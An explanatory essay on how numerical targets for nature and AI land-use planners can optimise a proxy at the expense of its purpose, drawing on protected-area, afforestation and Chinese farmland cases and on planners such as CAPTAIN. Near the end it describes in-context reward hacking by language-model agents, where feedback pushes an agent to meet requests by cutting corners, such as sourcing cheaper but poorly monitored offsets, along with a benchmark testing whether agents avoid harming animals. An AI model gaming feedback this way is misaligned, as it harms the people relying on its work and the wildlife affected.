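Governments have started to record ecosystem services alongside economic output. In 2021 the United Nations Statistical Commission adopted a standard for ecosystem accounts, covering the area and condition of ecosystems and the services they supply in physical units. The Commission gave the chapters on money values a lower status, as recognised principles and recommendations. Those chapters use exchange values, the prices at which services would be traded if a market existed, so that the results are comparable with national accounts. Exchange values leave out anything people would have been willing to pay above those prices.

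China has developed gross ecosystem product, which adds up the money value of the goods and services that an area's ecosystems provide to people in a year. In Qinghai province, researchers estimated that it was greater than gross domestic product in 2000 and about three-quarters of it in 2015. The ratio fell as the province's economy grew, so readers can learn little about the condition of the land from the ratio alone.

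Similarly, one formula in the Greater London Authority's official account for London multiplies the number of homes near green space by the average house price and by the percentage that green space adds to the price. If house prices rise by a tenth, so does this part of the parks' value, even if the parks haven't changed.

That is a sensible way to record benefits to people, but it makes a poor objective for an optimiser that also decides where people live. If the company builds another 50 homes in the path of the floods, the estate's marsh will protect 100 homes instead of 50, and its value will rise from £2,000 to £4,000 a year, even though it will hold no more water than before and 50 more households will be at risk.

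### When money values belong in an objective

A money value is easiest to defend when the benefit is largely financial, such as lower flood damage or a smaller water-treatment bill, and the company can identify who receives it. The value should come from a local study or several similar sites, and the plan should change only a small part of the ecosystem. The company should calculate benefits only for people who already live in the area, so that the optimiser can't raise the value by moving more people into danger.

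Even then, the company can work out how wrong the value would have to be to change the decision. Draining the marsh would earn £40,000. At a discount rate of 3%, keeping it is the better choice if the flood protection is worth more than £1,200 a year. The transferred value of £2,000 would have to be too high by more than two-thirds to make draining the better choice. An error of 39%, the median in the tests, would not change the decision, but an overestimate of 100% would. A local flood study is therefore worth buying if it costs much less than the amount at stake. If the discount rate is above 5%, draining is the better choice even if £2,000 is exactly right, so the company should set the rate before it sees the plans. It should also report that the £40,000 would go to the company and the flood damage would fall on the villagers.

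Using money values in an objective can't be justified when they come from a single figure for each land type, when missing services count as zero, or when the plan could destroy most of an ecosystem. Species at risk of extinction and places that people refuse to trade still need limits to protect them. If the company has only a general table of values, it can leave them out of the search and show them, with their ranges, beside each finished plan.

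## Recognising when a target has displaced its purpose

Governments pursued numerical targets for nature long before anyone gave one to an optimiser. They have tried to protect a set percentage of the world's land, cover a set area with trees and stop a country's farmland from shrinking. Some of these numbers rose or held steady while much of what they represented failed to improve or got worse. The first warning usually came from the kind of land people chose, years before anyone could have measured the effect on wildlife. The land company can look for the same warning by inspecting an optimiser's choices before they take effect.

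### Protecting 17% of the land

In 2010 the members of the UN's Convention on Biological Diversity agreed to protect 17% of the world's land by 2020, up from 13%. They also agreed that reserves should be in places that matter for biodiversity, represent the full range of ecosystems, connect with one another and be managed effectively. Good Morning America's *World meets 10-year target to increase area of protected land on Earth* (2021) reported that countries had met the area target.

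They did much worse on the rest. An ecoregion is a large area with its own mix of species, and *Trade-offs between nature and people in Ethiopia's protected areas* reports that only 44.5% of ecoregions on land had reached 17% protection in 2020. In *Prevent perverse outcomes from global protected area policy*, Barnes, Glew and colleagues compare this focus on area to judging healthcare by the number of hospital beds, without asking whether there are trained staff or whether the patients live.

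Venter, Magrach and colleagues (2018), in *Bias in protected-area location and its effects on long-term aspirations*, examined where new reserves went between 2004 and 2014. The expansion added 85 threatened vertebrate species to those represented in reserves. If governments had targeted unrepresented threatened vertebrates, they could have added 3,086 with the same area, or 2,553 at the same cost. Instead, they seem to have chosen places that avoided conflict with farming.

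Countries tended to put reserves on remote, steep land even before the target existed. In *High and Far*, Joppa and Pfaff (2009) mapped the reserves of 147 countries and tested what predicted whether a square kilometre was protected. Distance from roads significantly predicted protection in 134 countries, and reserves were farther from roads in 108 of them. Slope did so in 132, and reserves were on steeper land in 107 of them. The most strictly protected reserves were higher, steeper and more remote than other reserves. The pattern for farming was weaker. Reserves were on less suitable land in 76 countries and more suitable land in 56, a difference that could be due to chance.

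Area seems to have been a poor guide to conservation even before 2010, and governments went on choosing the same kind of land. This explanation fits the evidence and is simpler than Goodhart's law, under which area would have been a good guide before 2010 and a worse one afterwards. The land company faces the same practical problem under either explanation, but the remedy is different, because keeping a target secret can't help if the measure was poor before anyone pursued it.

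As soon as a government drew a boundary, anyone with a map of slopes and roads could see the early sign by comparing the land inside with the rest of the country. *Targeting Global Protected Area Expansion for Imperiled Biodiversity* warned in 2014, six years before the deadline, that countries could meet the target without protecting the threatened species on more valuable land.

Many reserves still did some good. A remote reserve looks effective compared with average unprotected land because nobody was likely to clear it anyway. Joppa and Pfaff corrected for this in later work by comparing protected land with similar unprotected land. *Forest Loss in Protected Areas and Intact Forest Landscapes* reports that the correction reduced the estimated benefit in 80% of countries, but that protection still slowed the loss of natural land in 75% of them.

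### Why area and representation miss avoided loss

Pressey, Visconti and colleagues (2021) argue in *The mismeasure of conservation* that countries should set targets for impact, which they define as the loss that protection avoids plus the recovery it promotes, compared with what would have happened without protection. They say almost all targets for protected areas use measures that give no information about impact and may draw money away from the places where protection would have the most impact.

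Suppose a country can protect 1,000 square kilometres of either mountain or lowland habitat. Without protection, people would clear 1% of the mountain habitat and 40% of the lowland habitat over the next 20 years. Either reserve would add 1,000 square kilometres to the country's total protected area, but if both worked perfectly, the mountain reserve would prevent the loss of 10 square kilometres of habitat and the lowland reserve would prevent the loss of 400.

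Measuring representation, the share of each species' range or each ecosystem that lies inside reserves, stops a country from protecting only mountains. But the country can still choose the easiest land to protect within each ecosystem. If half of a forest type grows on cliffs and half grows beside a road, the country can protect 30% of that type by reserving only the cliffs.

There are good arguments against always protecting the most threatened land. A road may reach the mountain in 30 years, and protecting the land will cost more by then. A target for avoided loss also depends on a forecast, which people can exaggerate just as they exaggerate the baselines for offsets. Pressey and colleagues reply that predicting impact in space and time is feasible. Even a rough forecast would be enough to choose between the two reserves in this example, because the mountain would be equally good only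 if the forecast overstated the threat to the lowland fortyfold.

### Large reserves in quiet seas

The target was to protect 10% of the sea by 2020. Coverage was still 8.4% in the official progress report for 2024, according to Carbon Brief's *Revealed* (2025). The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) has since announced that 10% of the ocean is officially protected.

Fleury, O'Hara and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritizing reducing impacts on species to minimize residual reserves*, explain that short deadlines favour protecting one huge area that few people use, perhaps around an overseas territory, because this is quicker than protecting several busy fishing grounds. Conservationists call the result a residual reserve, meaning one in a place where people were already doing little harm. Poor management is a separate problem. Barnes and colleagues cite a finding that only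 30% of marine reserves had the capacity for effective management.

Fleury and colleagues tested whether a different objective would lead to better sites. They used the planning program prioritizr to design three global networks of reserves for 773 threatened marine species. The first covered 30% of each species' range at the lowest cost to fishing. For the second, they ignored ranges and aimed to reduce the harm to each species from fishing, accidental catches, shipping and habitat damage. For the third, they combined both aims.

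| What the plan had to achieve | Planning units protected | Cost to fishing | Reduction in harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of each range | 43,826 | $10.9 billion | 17.3% |
| Less harm to each species | 17,660 | $6.5 billion | 19.6% |
| Both | 44,115 | $11.7 billion | 21.0% |

The plan aimed at reducing harm achieved more than the first plan while using 60% less area and costing 40% less. Fleury and colleagues still think it is probably unrealistic, because it closes the places where people earn most from the sea. The third plan looks more practical because it keeps the 30% commitment and reduces harm by about a fifth more than the first plan, with less than 1% more area and 7% more cost. All these benefits are modelled, and the model doesn't include boats moving to other waters when a reserve closes their usual ones.

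At sea, the early sign that the target has displaced its purpose is a new reserve that will stop little or no fishing. If no boats fished there before and none were likely to, the reserve adds to the total protected area without making the fish any safer.

### The 30% target in 2026

In 2022 countries adopted a new target of conserving 30% of land and sea by 2030, again with conditions on quality. More than 50 countries and territories already report that they protect or conserve 30% of their land and inland waters, according to Campaign for Nature's *30x30 Global Assessment 2026* (2026). The group campaigns for the target but concedes in the report that reaching 30% is only part of the task.

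Some evidence suggests that reserves now cover important sites better than they cover ordinary land. Campaign for Nature's *30x30 Assessment* (2026) puts overall protection at 19.6% and protection of key biodiversity areas, which are sites of particular importance for species, at 52%. This doesn't settle whether the reserves prevent losses, since an important site may also be remote.

The conditions on quality are again getting less attention than the percentage. *COP17* (Dwyer, 2026) summarises a UN review from October, which found that countries' own targets matched the qualitative parts of the 30% target less well. The review also found little monitoring of some of those parts, such as recognition of Indigenous territories. Many countries have not adopted the percentage either. In February 2025 Carbon Brief found that 70 of the 137 countries with plans had not committed to 30% of both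 land and sea. A few others had pledged 30% of their "areas of particular importance", which can be much less than 30% of the country.

### Counting trees on grassland

Governments usually make forest pledges in hectares. *Forest landscape restoration* reports that 31 African countries have promised to restore between 94 and 126 million hectares. A hectare of saplings is easy to photograph and report, regardless of what grew there before.

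Wijenayake (2026) used a model covering 8,428 plant and animal species to map where new forest would help both the climate and wildlife, and where it would help only the climate. For each place, the map compares the carbon that trees could store with how suitable the habitat would be for species. In moist tropical forest regions, many places do well on both. Temperate grassland could store a moderate amount of carbon, so a planner who counted only carbon would plant trees on some of it, even though it is the temperate habitat where planting is least suitable for wildlife.

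The map is too coarse for choosing a field. It assumes that people plant native trees, which they often don't, and its habitat score is itself a proxy. Actual projects provide some evidence, though. A botanic gardens charity helps to run a scheme that certifies land projects if they benefit biodiversity. The charity's head told Mongabay, an environmental news site, that some projects had failed the assessment because they planted native trees in grassland and displaced the species living there. This shows that the problem occurs but not how common it is.

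Deciding what counts as missing forest is part of the problem. Someone who regards a savanna as degraded forest will record planting trees there as restoration. *A practice-led assessment of landscape restoration potential in a biodiversity hotspot* examined an African landscape where forest and savanna are mixed. The savanna already held about as much plant material as ecologists would expect for the climate, which suggests that most of the savanna is natural. But people had turned some forest there into savanna by clearing, grazing and burning, so a planner needs to know the history of each site.

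If a country counts plantations as forest, it can clear 100 hectares of old woodland, plant 100 hectares of eucalyptus and report no change in forest area. Planted forest grew by 123 million hectares worldwide between 1990 and 2020, according to statistics cited in *Revegetation re-carbonizes soil*.

Money for planting can also draw attention away from forests still standing. *Influence of funding fads and donor interests on international aid for conservation* includes interviews with people who run reserves in Madagascar. Many conservationists felt pressure to start restoration because funding was available for it. One manager said that planting would not stop illegal logging or charcoal burning, and that the staff would rather protect the forest they already had.

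The early sign here is the state of the land before planting. According to Mongabay, Wijenayake counts planting as afforestation, rather than reforestation, if the land has had no forest for at least 30 years. Planners can often check this from old satellite images. The images won't show whether the land was always open or people cleared it longer ago, so if much of a programme's planting would be afforestation, someone should look into the land's history and survey what lives there before planting. Counting how many saplings survive afterwards would miss the problem, because the trees do the most damage to the grassland under them when they flourish.

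### Replacing farmland hectare for hectare in China

Since 1998 Chinese law has required that new farmland replace farmland lost to construction. *Cropland redistribution to marginal lands undermines environmental sustainability* (Kuang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) used satellite images to track China's farmland between 1990 and 2015. The total rose only slightly, from 138.0 to 139.5 million hectares, but 11.2 million hectares of fields had disappeared and 12.6 million had appeared elsewhere.

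Most of the losses were in regions with good farmland, where cities were spreading. Nearly three-quarters of the new land was of moderate or poor quality, much of it in the dry north-west and the north-east. A hectare yields about 8.5 tonnes of grain a year in the south-east, 4.5 in the north-east and 2.9 in the north-west. Holding yields at recent levels, Kuang and colleagues estimate that the shift cut grain production by 4.5%, enough to feed 57 million people. (China's actual harvest could still grow, because yields were rising.)

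In the north-east, about half of the added farmland came from grassland and a third from wetland. Kuang and colleagues estimate that the new farming destroyed 3.1% of natural habitat. They also estimate that it increased irrigation water use by 34%, fertiliser use by 20% and wind erosion by 3.5% across the country's farmland.

The replacement rule can't explain all of this. Some of the ploughing came before 1998, and Kuang and colleagues also mention better irrigation, a warmer and wetter climate in some oases, and the end of a farm tax in 2006. But the rule let officials record a drained marsh as full compensation for a rice field.

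There was an early warning in the statistics, which from 1997 onwards increasingly showed that flat, fertile farmland was being replaced with remote, poor land, according to *Reclamation of Cultivated Land Reserves in Northeast China*. In 2004 the government added a requirement to match quality as well as area. It later began to let some provinces make up their losses in other provinces, which made it easier to plough new land far from the cities responsible for the losses.

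Matching quality deals with the food problem, but it can make the damage to nature worse. If the rule had demanded equal harvests, each hectare lost in the south-east would have needed about three new hectares in the north-west, which would have meant ploughing about three times as much grassland. A wetland can also make excellent farmland, so a quality test wouldn't protect it. Kuang and colleagues would rather keep cities off the best fields and farming out of fragile areas.

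The land company could repeat this mistake on a small scale. If it asks the optimiser to keep the estate's farmland at 200 hectares, the optimiser can put houses on the best field and plough the heath to replace it.

### The Red List Index as a target

As a remedy, Barnes and colleagues recommend targeting the outcome itself. They point to the global target on extinction, which tracks what happens to species using the Red List Index and the Living Planet Index. But Newton had argued in 2011 that even the Red List Index would lose the information that makes it useful if governments made it a target.

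An agency that wanted to raise the index would spend its money on species close to the boundary between two categories. Suppose one bird needs 50 more adults to move from Endangered to Vulnerable, while another needs 30 years of work to leave Critically Endangered. Helping the first would raise the index sooner, even if the second will die out without help. The agency might also press assessors to settle doubtful cases in its favour. Newton therefore wanted safeguards against manipulation of both the index and the assessments behind it.

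There is little evidence on whether this has happened. In the UN review that Dwyer summarises, about 70% of countries had addressed at least half of the elements of the extinction target, but its key indicators showed 0% progress. This is indirect evidence that governments had not learned to inflate those indicators, since inflated indicators would presumably look better. It doesn't rule out less visible distortions, such as money shifting towards species near a boundary while others decline.

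A second team could reassess a sample of species without knowing their official categories, to check for pressure on the original assessors. Researchers could also compare species that were about to change category with similar ones that weren't, to see whether the first group received more of the money.

Barnes and Newton worry about different failures. A hectare total can rise without any benefit to wildlife, even if everybody reports it honestly. An outcome index is less prone to that problem, but the people judged by it have a reason to influence the assessment. The index is still the better choice where someone independent can assess it and the actions in question can change it.

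### How people raised the numbers

People raised these numbers in four main ways, and each is visible in a different place:

| What people did | Example | What to check early |
|---|---|---|
| Chose easy units | Reserves on steep land far from roads | How the chosen land differs from the land they passed over |
| Changed the category | Savanna recorded as degraded forest | How much of the gain comes from relabelling |
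| Moved the harm | Grassland ploughed to replace fields near cities | What happens outside the area being counted |
| Neglected what wasn't counted | Planting drives that drew staff away from standing forest | Something valuable that earns no credit |

Hardly any of this required cheating. The Chinese fields existed and the remote reserves were legally protected, so an auditor who checked only whether the reports were true would have found little wrong. Several of these problems can also occur together, as when someone ploughs a wetland to replace a rice field, which both uses easy land and moves the harm.

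An optimiser will choose easy units unprompted, because it looks for the way to meet a requirement with the least loss to its objective. Fortunately, this problem is easy to detect, because the company can run the search again without the requirement. Suppose it requires 40 hectares of the estate to stay wild. If 35 of those hectares are too wet or steep to develop and stay wild in both plans, the requirement has saved only 5. The 35 may still deserve legal protection, in case a later owner can afford to develop them. Governments can't rerun history without their protected areas, so Joppa and Pfaff had to look for similar land that nobody had protected.

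The other three need decisions before the search begins. An optimiser can change a category only if someone lets it, so an ecologist should fix the type of every parcel in advance. The company can detect harm that moves elsewhere only if it counts some of what happens beyond its own boundary. If a plan removes 100 cattle to make room for trees, the company should ask where that beef will come from instead. Neglect is the hardest to prevent because no objective includes everything. The company can check the results against a held-out measure, which it doesn't give the optimiser as an objective. On an estate where the objective counts trees, that measure could be a survey of grassland butterflies.

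### A target that put reserves in better places

American reserves, like those elsewhere, tend to be on high, steep and remote land. The National Wildlife Refuge System is an exception. Joppa and Pfaff note that it targets breeding populations of birds that need certain kinds of habitat, and that its refuges tend to be on lower ground with richer soil than most reserves.

A programme judged by hectares can meet its target by protecting cliffs, but one judged by breeding ducks has to protect the marshes where they breed, even if farmers want the same land. This is evidence that the aim improved the choice of sites. It doesn't show that the refuges increased bird numbers, which would require a comparison with similar marshes outside them.

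An area target has some advantages over a bird target. Barnes and colleagues accept that a percentage is simple, cheap to measure and good at motivating governments, whereas outcomes can take years to appear and cost more to monitor. They also warn that pressure to do more can vanish once a country passes its threshold, and suggest committing to a rate of progress instead. An optimiser has the same problem when the target is a constraint, because if the target is 40 hectares, it gains nothing from the 41st.

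The land company could keep its requirement for 40 wild hectares and also require that at least 15 of them be land that lapwings already use and that the most profitable plan would have developed. Protecting the birds' land would then reduce profit, and the company could see by how much.

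## Writing the objective: what AI planners did with different ones

A government cannot go back and pursue a different target, but researchers can run an AI planner many times on similar landscapes, changing only the objective to see how much of the result is due to it. The experiments also show what planners do when the numbers in an objective are wrong.

### How CAPTAIN works

CAPTAIN is a planner that uses reinforcement learning to choose land for protection. Silvestro, Goria and colleagues (2022), in *Improving biodiversity protection through artificial intelligence*, describe its main parts:

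- A simulated ecosystem. Each cell of a grid holds individuals of many species, which die, spread and replace one another. Human disturbance grows over time, raising death rates and reducing the number of individuals a cell can support. The climate changes too, and species differ in how well they tolerate both pressures.
- A budget. Protecting land costs money, and costs more where disturbance is greater. The agent can usually protect one block of 25 cells at each time step, as long as it can afford the block.
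- An agent. A neural network receives a few facts about each block, such as its price, its number of rare species and how many of its species no protected block contains yet. From these it calculates a probability of protecting each block.
- A reward. This is usually the total value of the species that survive. If every species has the same value, the agent learns to prevent as many extinctions as it can. If the values are timber prices, it learns to save the species that sell for most. The reward can also be the number of protected cells, whatever lives in them.

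Protecting a block immediately cuts disturbance there to a low level and keeps it low, but the climate in the block goes on changing.

### Species, money or area

The team trained agents on three objectives and tested each in 250 simulations, against a policy that protected blocks at random with the same budget.

| Objective | Average result for species, compared with random protection |
|---|---|
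| Lose as few species as possible | About 26% more species saved |
| Lose as little economic value as possible | 10.9% fewer species lost |
| Protect as much area as possible | 13.6% more species lost |

The agent that maximised area protected 27.6% more cells than the random policy by buying the cheapest blocks. Because the price rises with disturbance, those were the blocks that people were disturbing least. Governments chose remote, steep land for their reserves in much the same way, but they had to avoid conflict with farmers, whereas a fixed budget and a reward for area were enough to lead the agent to the least disturbed blocks.

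The species results for the economic and area objectives varied so much between simulations that neither differed significantly from random protection. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that maximising area is worse for species than choosing blocks at random. It does show that an agent can protect far more land without any detectable benefit to species. (Silvestro and colleagues state the 26% as species saved and the other figures as species lost, although their charts plot all three on one scale.)

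In one simulation, the agent that minimised extinctions picked blocks whose species differed, rather than simply buying those with the most species. Its ten blocks therefore contained 447 species between them, more than any of 10,000 random sets of ten. Only 421 species survived, since protection could not stop the climate from changing.

### Repeated rough surveys and one perfect survey

The 26% result came from an agent that received a full count of every species at each time step. The team also tested cheaper monitoring. With repeated surveys that recorded only which species were present, with the kind of errors volunteers make, the agent saved 24.9% more species than random protection. With only one perfect count, taken at the start, it saved 20% more. Both kinds of repeated survey beat random protection in 97.2% of simulations, and the single count did so in 91.2%.

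The single survey went out of date as disturbance spread and species moved. Every kind of survey cost the same in the simulation, so if full counts cost more in practice, volunteers' lists would look even better. For a land company that will buy or protect land over many years, the result is an argument for spending less on the first survey and keeping some money for later ones. The advantage of repeating surveys would probably be smaller on land that hardly changes, such as old woodland.

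### CAPTAIN against an older planner

Silvestro and colleagues also compared CAPTAIN with Marxan, which they describe as the most widely used planning program. When both had to spend the whole budget at once, CAPTAIN did better in 64% of simulations and reduced species loss by 9.2% on average. When both could protect one block at a time, it did better in 77.2% and reduced losses by 18.5%.

The test conditions favoured CAPTAIN. The team had trained it in the same kind of simulated world as the test, and for the outcome being scored. Marxan normally looks for the cheapest way to meet a set target, so the team had to adapt it to a fixed budget.

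A test with data from Madagascar was closer to Marxan's usual job. The planners had to protect at least 10% of the range of each of 1,517 tree species. CAPTAIN met the target for every species in 68% of runs, and Marxan did so in 2% at most. The target concerned only how much of each range lay inside reserves. Nobody tested whether the trees would survive there, and the ranges came from models.

### Restoration and company reports

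A 2025 version of CAPTAIN plans restoration using a weighted reward for carbon, biodiversity and cost. In simulations, Silvestro and colleagues found that even a low or moderate emphasis on biodiversity moved restoration to places that disproportionately helped threatened species, though the plans captured less carbon in total. This suggests a company shouldn't assume that a small weight on biodiversity will have only a small effect. The places that store the most carbon may store only slightly more than places that are much better for rare species.

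They also propose valuing biodiversity credits in relation to carbon credits and selling the two together, so that restoration can pay for itself in places where it currently doesn't. Suppose a carbon-only plan captures 1,000 tonnes, while a plan that also helps a rare tree captures 900. The biodiversity credits then have to earn at least as much as the missing 100 tonnes would have. This minimum is based on the seller's lost carbon income and may be very different from what the tree is worth.

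Silvestro, Goria and colleagues (2025) conclude in *The 30 by 30 biodiversity commitment and financial disclosure* that companies often report their effects on nature using simplistic metrics, which can bring much smaller benefits to nature than more comprehensive approaches. The team develops CAPTAIN, so it has an interest in showing that better software helps. Still, a crude metric does more damage when a company uses it to choose land as well as to write its annual report.

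### The land values at Lake Malawi

The Lake Malawi planner has a reasonable-sounding goal, to maximise the total value of ecosystem services. The trouble is in the values:

| Type of land the agent can change | Dollars per hectare per year | Scaled value |
|---|---|---|
| Crops, with a 1.35 multiplier | 332 | 0.29 |
| Built land | 295 | 0.26 |
| Crops, without the multiplier | 246 | 0.22 |
| Trees | 238 | 0.21 |
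| Rangeland | 184 | 0.16 |
| Bare ground | 0 | 0 |

Yao took the ratios between these values from the 2014 global table by Costanza and colleagues, then scaled them all to fit a local study that had valued a wetland in southern Malawi at $554 per hectare. Multiplying every value by the same number keeps their order, so although the figures look local, built land still outranks trees, as it did in the global table. The urban value in that table seems to have come from parks.

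The agent works on patches of 100 cells, each covering 25 hectares. With each move it converts up to a fifth of one cell from one type of land to another, and its reward is the resulting change in *V*:

V = land values + C(trees) + 4C(crops) + 2C(built) − 6P + 5B

The land values are the scaled values in the table, multiplied by each type's share of each cell and added up. Each *C* rises when land of its type is clustered. *P* measures crops and buildings next to water, and *B* measures trees next to water. These five spatial terms are logarithms so that one huge cluster can't outweigh everything else.

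Counting only the land values, turning a cell of rangeland into trees adds 0.21 − 0.16 = 0.05, while turning it into built land adds 0.10, so the agent gains twice as much by building.

Yao trained three versions:

| Version | Value of crops | What the agent mainly did |
|---|---|---|
| Land values only | $246 | Spread built land aggressively |
| Land values and spatial terms | $246 | Made mixed changes, with clustered buildings and more trees by the water |
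| Land values, spatial terms and crop multiplier | $332 | Turned bare ground and rangeland into crops |

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the objective, because the values-only version used default training settings and the others used settings that Yao had tuned. But we would expect the same result from the table of values. If only those values count, the best plan puts buildings on every available cell, except where a rule forbids new ones beside the water.

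The multiplier stands for the expected benefits of regenerative agriculture, which aims to restore soil while producing food. It only had to exceed 295/246, or about 1.2, for crops to have a higher value than built land, so a single debatable number largely determined what the agent did with the rangeland. The agent cannot change how anyone farms, so it receives the bonus for regenerative farming on every hectare of crops it creates.

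### A limit that could not bind

The Lake Malawi planner also had a water-cycle safeguard, which was supposed to stop a run if evapotranspiration (the water that land and plants release into the air) fell too far. Yao set the permitted fall at 100%, the largest fall possible, so the safeguard could never stop a run.

A stricter setting might not have helped much. Yao's figures for each type of land imply that covering all the changeable land in the study area with buildings would reduce its evapotranspiration by only about 7%, so even a 10% limit would have allowed that plan. Before relying on any limit, the land company can calculate the figure for the worst plan it can imagine and check that the limit rules it out.

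### Whether the repairs fix the values

Some of Yao's additions correct an omission. A value per hectare is the same wherever the hectare is, but trees beside a lake can filter runoff that trees on a distant hill cannot. The terms for land beside water make the agent's objective depend on location.

None of the additions changes the $295 for built land or the $238 for trees, so they mask that error only where they apply. Away from the water, a new building still adds more land value than new trees do, and the weight for clustering buildings is twice the weight for clustering trees. The crop multiplier masks the error by putting another type of land above both.

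Fixing the values would mean giving roofs and roads their own value. The planner could instead leave built land alone and let people decide how many homes the area needs.

Yao argues that weighted terms are more flexible than hard rules alone, because planners can adjust them to suit different priorities. That flexibility also makes it easy to keep adding terms until the map looks sensible, though perhaps only in the place where someone tuned it. The values-only run is therefore worth copying. If the company first runs its own planner on the values alone, it will see what they favour before other terms hide it.

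The trained agent also did worse than a simple rule that always made the most rewarding next move. Across 24 test patches, the rule raised *V* by 12.95 on average, while the agent raised it by 8.50. The objective penalised building near water, and the rule cleared all the crops and buildings beside the water, but the agent left some. Yao suggests that this is partly because the agent receives data only on the types of land it can change, so it probably can't tell where the water is.

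### Planners that offer several plans

Some planners produce many plans and let people choose among them, instead of setting the weights in advance. They search for Pareto-efficient plans, which can't be improved on one objective without getting worse on another.

Young, Francon and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Effective Policies for Land-Use Planning with Neuroevolution*, gave their planner two objectives, to reduce carbon emissions and to change as little land as possible. Their program breeds neural networks over 100 generations, combining and randomly altering the ones that do best. Each network recommends new land uses for any place in the world. The networks cannot recommend changes to cities or to land that people have never cleared, which rules out Yao's mistake with built land. The planner has no measure of biodiversity.

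Most of the program's plans turned cropland into forest, which could cause food shortages. The team had to notice this problem and add a third objective, to change as little cropland as possible, before the program found plans that converted more pasture instead. Some of these plans beat a carefully designed rule of thumb on all three objectives.

One of the evolved two-objective plans changed 19.7% of the land on average and captured about 18 tonnes of carbon per hectare, against 14 for the best rule of thumb with almost the same amount of change. Yet in a place-by-place comparison, the evolved plan was better on both objectives in only one of 24,204 places. It captured more carbon overall by changing a few places drastically. The rule of thumb could change at most 35% of any one place, while the evolved plan only had to keep its average change low. Similarly, an optimiser that limits only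 the total harm to an estate can leave most fields untouched and ruin one, so each field needs its own limit if that matters.

The team also needed a fast model to predict emissions, because the full carbon model was too slow to run during the search. On worldwide historical data, a random forest model was slightly more accurate than a neural network. But it predicted only small effects for very large changes in land use, which are rare in the historical record and common in the plans the search proposes. The team chose the neural network because it handled these large changes better, which mattered more for the search than a slight advantage in average accuracy.

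### Great Britain under 231 sets of weights

In *Strategic land reallocation enhances carbon sequestration and biodiversity protection*, Gall, Harwood and colleagues divided rural Great Britain into 814,004 squares. Each can be arable land, pasture, timber plantation or semi-natural habitat. The planner scores every option for production, carbon and biodiversity, and picks the best use for every square under each of 231 sets of weights.

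A planner using weights is less likely to miss a good compromise with so many squares than on an estate with a few fields, because it can convert slightly more or fewer squares.

Only eight of the 231 plans made none of the three scores worse than today's. They would change the use of 52.5% to 60% of the land. All eight turn some semi-natural grassland into pasture, even though they look ideal for a company that wants profit without harm.

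Two of the measures help to explain this. The biodiversity score combines the chance of finding each of 86 priority species with a fixed value for habitat condition. That value is 0.1 for pasture, 0.3 for semi-natural grassland and between 0.33 and 0.7 for other semi-natural habitats. Even a newly planted broadleaved wood gets 0.33, slightly more than a grassland that may be centuries old. Old grassland is therefore one of the habitats whose loss lowers the score least. The production score counts semi-natural land as producing nothing, although sheep and cattle already graze much of this grassland. Turning it into pasture therefore appears to create more food than it would.

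Gall and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They also point out that the biodiversity score treats each square separately, so it can't reflect how far a whole habitat type has already declined. A plan that makes no score worse can still harm nature if it damages something the scores undervalue.

They call a change robust if it appears under many sets of weights. For example, planting broadleaved woodland on grassland where crops would grow poorly is a good choice under a wide range of priorities. This helps when people disagree about how much nature matters compared with food, but not when they disagree about the biodiversity score, because all 231 plans use the same one. The land company would need to repeat the whole exercise with a different score to see whether the same changes appear.

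### Three plans for Canada

Canada has promised to protect 30% of its land. In *Maximizing Nature-Based Solutions Using Artificial Intelligence to Align Global Biodiversity*, Alejo, Luers and colleagues (2026) used CAPTAIN to choose the 17.75% still to be protected. For each plan, CAPTAIN looked for land with threatened species and one other benefit. The table compares the plans' averages with those for existing reserves. Lower figures for water mean that lakes and rivers have changed less.

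| | Threatened species per 100 km² | Ecological integrity | Carbon, tonnes per hectare | Change in surface water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reserves | 7.73 | 0.64 | 280 | 9.9% |
| Integrity plan | 5.60 | 0.84 | 350 | 10.5% |
| Carbon plan | 8.21 | 0.72 | 565 | 9.3% |
| Water plan | 9.12 | 0.67 | 197 | 6.0% |

All three plans aimed to protect threatened species, but the integrity plan covers fewer of them per square kilometre than the existing reserves do. More than 30% of its land is in the Arctic. Alejo and colleagues favour the carbon plan, which improves on the existing reserves in every column. They write that the water plan also stores more carbon than the existing reserves, but by their own figures it stores less.

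The integrity measure compares the area and connectedness of species' habitat in 2020 with those in 1992, so land that farmers ploughed before 1992 can score well if little has changed since. In a separate set of restoration plans, the plan with the highest integrity (0.86) had 56% of its land in the Prairies, a region dominated by farming.

Each plan includes the second benefit as a cost. In the integrity plan, land with low integrity has a high cost, although no money is involved. For the carbon plan, the team cut the cost to a tenth on land where lost carbon would not recover by 2050. This reduction acts as a weight, and the team chose it after seeing that halving the cost, or leaving it unchanged, gave less balanced results.

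They also assigned the maximum cost to land under moderate or high human pressure, which steers new reserves away from conflict. It may also steer them away from places where protection would prevent the most damage.

### Tests of language-model agents

A land company might use an agent built on a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, instead of a specialised planner. The agent can read reports, write to sellers and revise a plan as answers come in.

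*LCO* (2026) describes one way this can go wrong, called in-context reward hacking. The agent acts, sees the result and acts again. If people score its work for helpfulness and safety, the agent is reward hacking when its helpfulness score rises above its starting level while its safety score falls below its starting level. Feedback during the task is enough to cause this, without any retraining.

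For example, suppose the company asks for cheaper offset units. The agent finds some at £30,000, is told this is too much, and comes back with £25,000 and then £20,000. Each answer meets the request better than the last, but the units are cheaper because their sellers do less monitoring. *LCO*'s remedy is to reward progress on the task while penalising side effects at every step. That again amounts to profit minus weighted harm, so someone still has to measure the harm.

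*HarvestBench* (2026) tests whether language-model agents will use extra fuel to avoid killing animals. The task's stated goal never mentions the harm, but the model can see the animal. Earlier benchmarks asked models for their views on animals, whereas this one measures what they give up to avoid harming them. This matters to a company because a model that writes warmly about wildlife may still choose the route that uses less fuel. *HarvestBench* also cites research in which models tended to justify harm to farmed animals but not to other animals, so whether an agent avoids harm may depend on the kind of animal.

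Most harm on an estate is harder to notice than harm to an animal in plain view. Draining a field may kill newts in a pond half a mile away, months later, and the only clue may be a line in an old survey. *HarvestBench* contrasts its approach with that of another test, TAC, which measures whether a model will raise a harm that nothing in the task points to. A land agent would need to do well on both tests.

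The company can adapt the design to its own work by giving the agent a goal that mentions only profit and putting a record of breeding lapwings in an appendix. It can then repeat the task with the cost of sparing the birds' field set at £1,000, £10,000 and £100,000, and again with no lapwings in the files. The results will show whether the birds affect the plan, at what cost the agent stops sparing the field, and whether it tells anyone. A conventional optimiser would build on the field in every case, because lapwings are not in its objective. A language model may spare the birds without being told to, but the company still needs to set an explicit limit.

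### How far these planners guide real decisions

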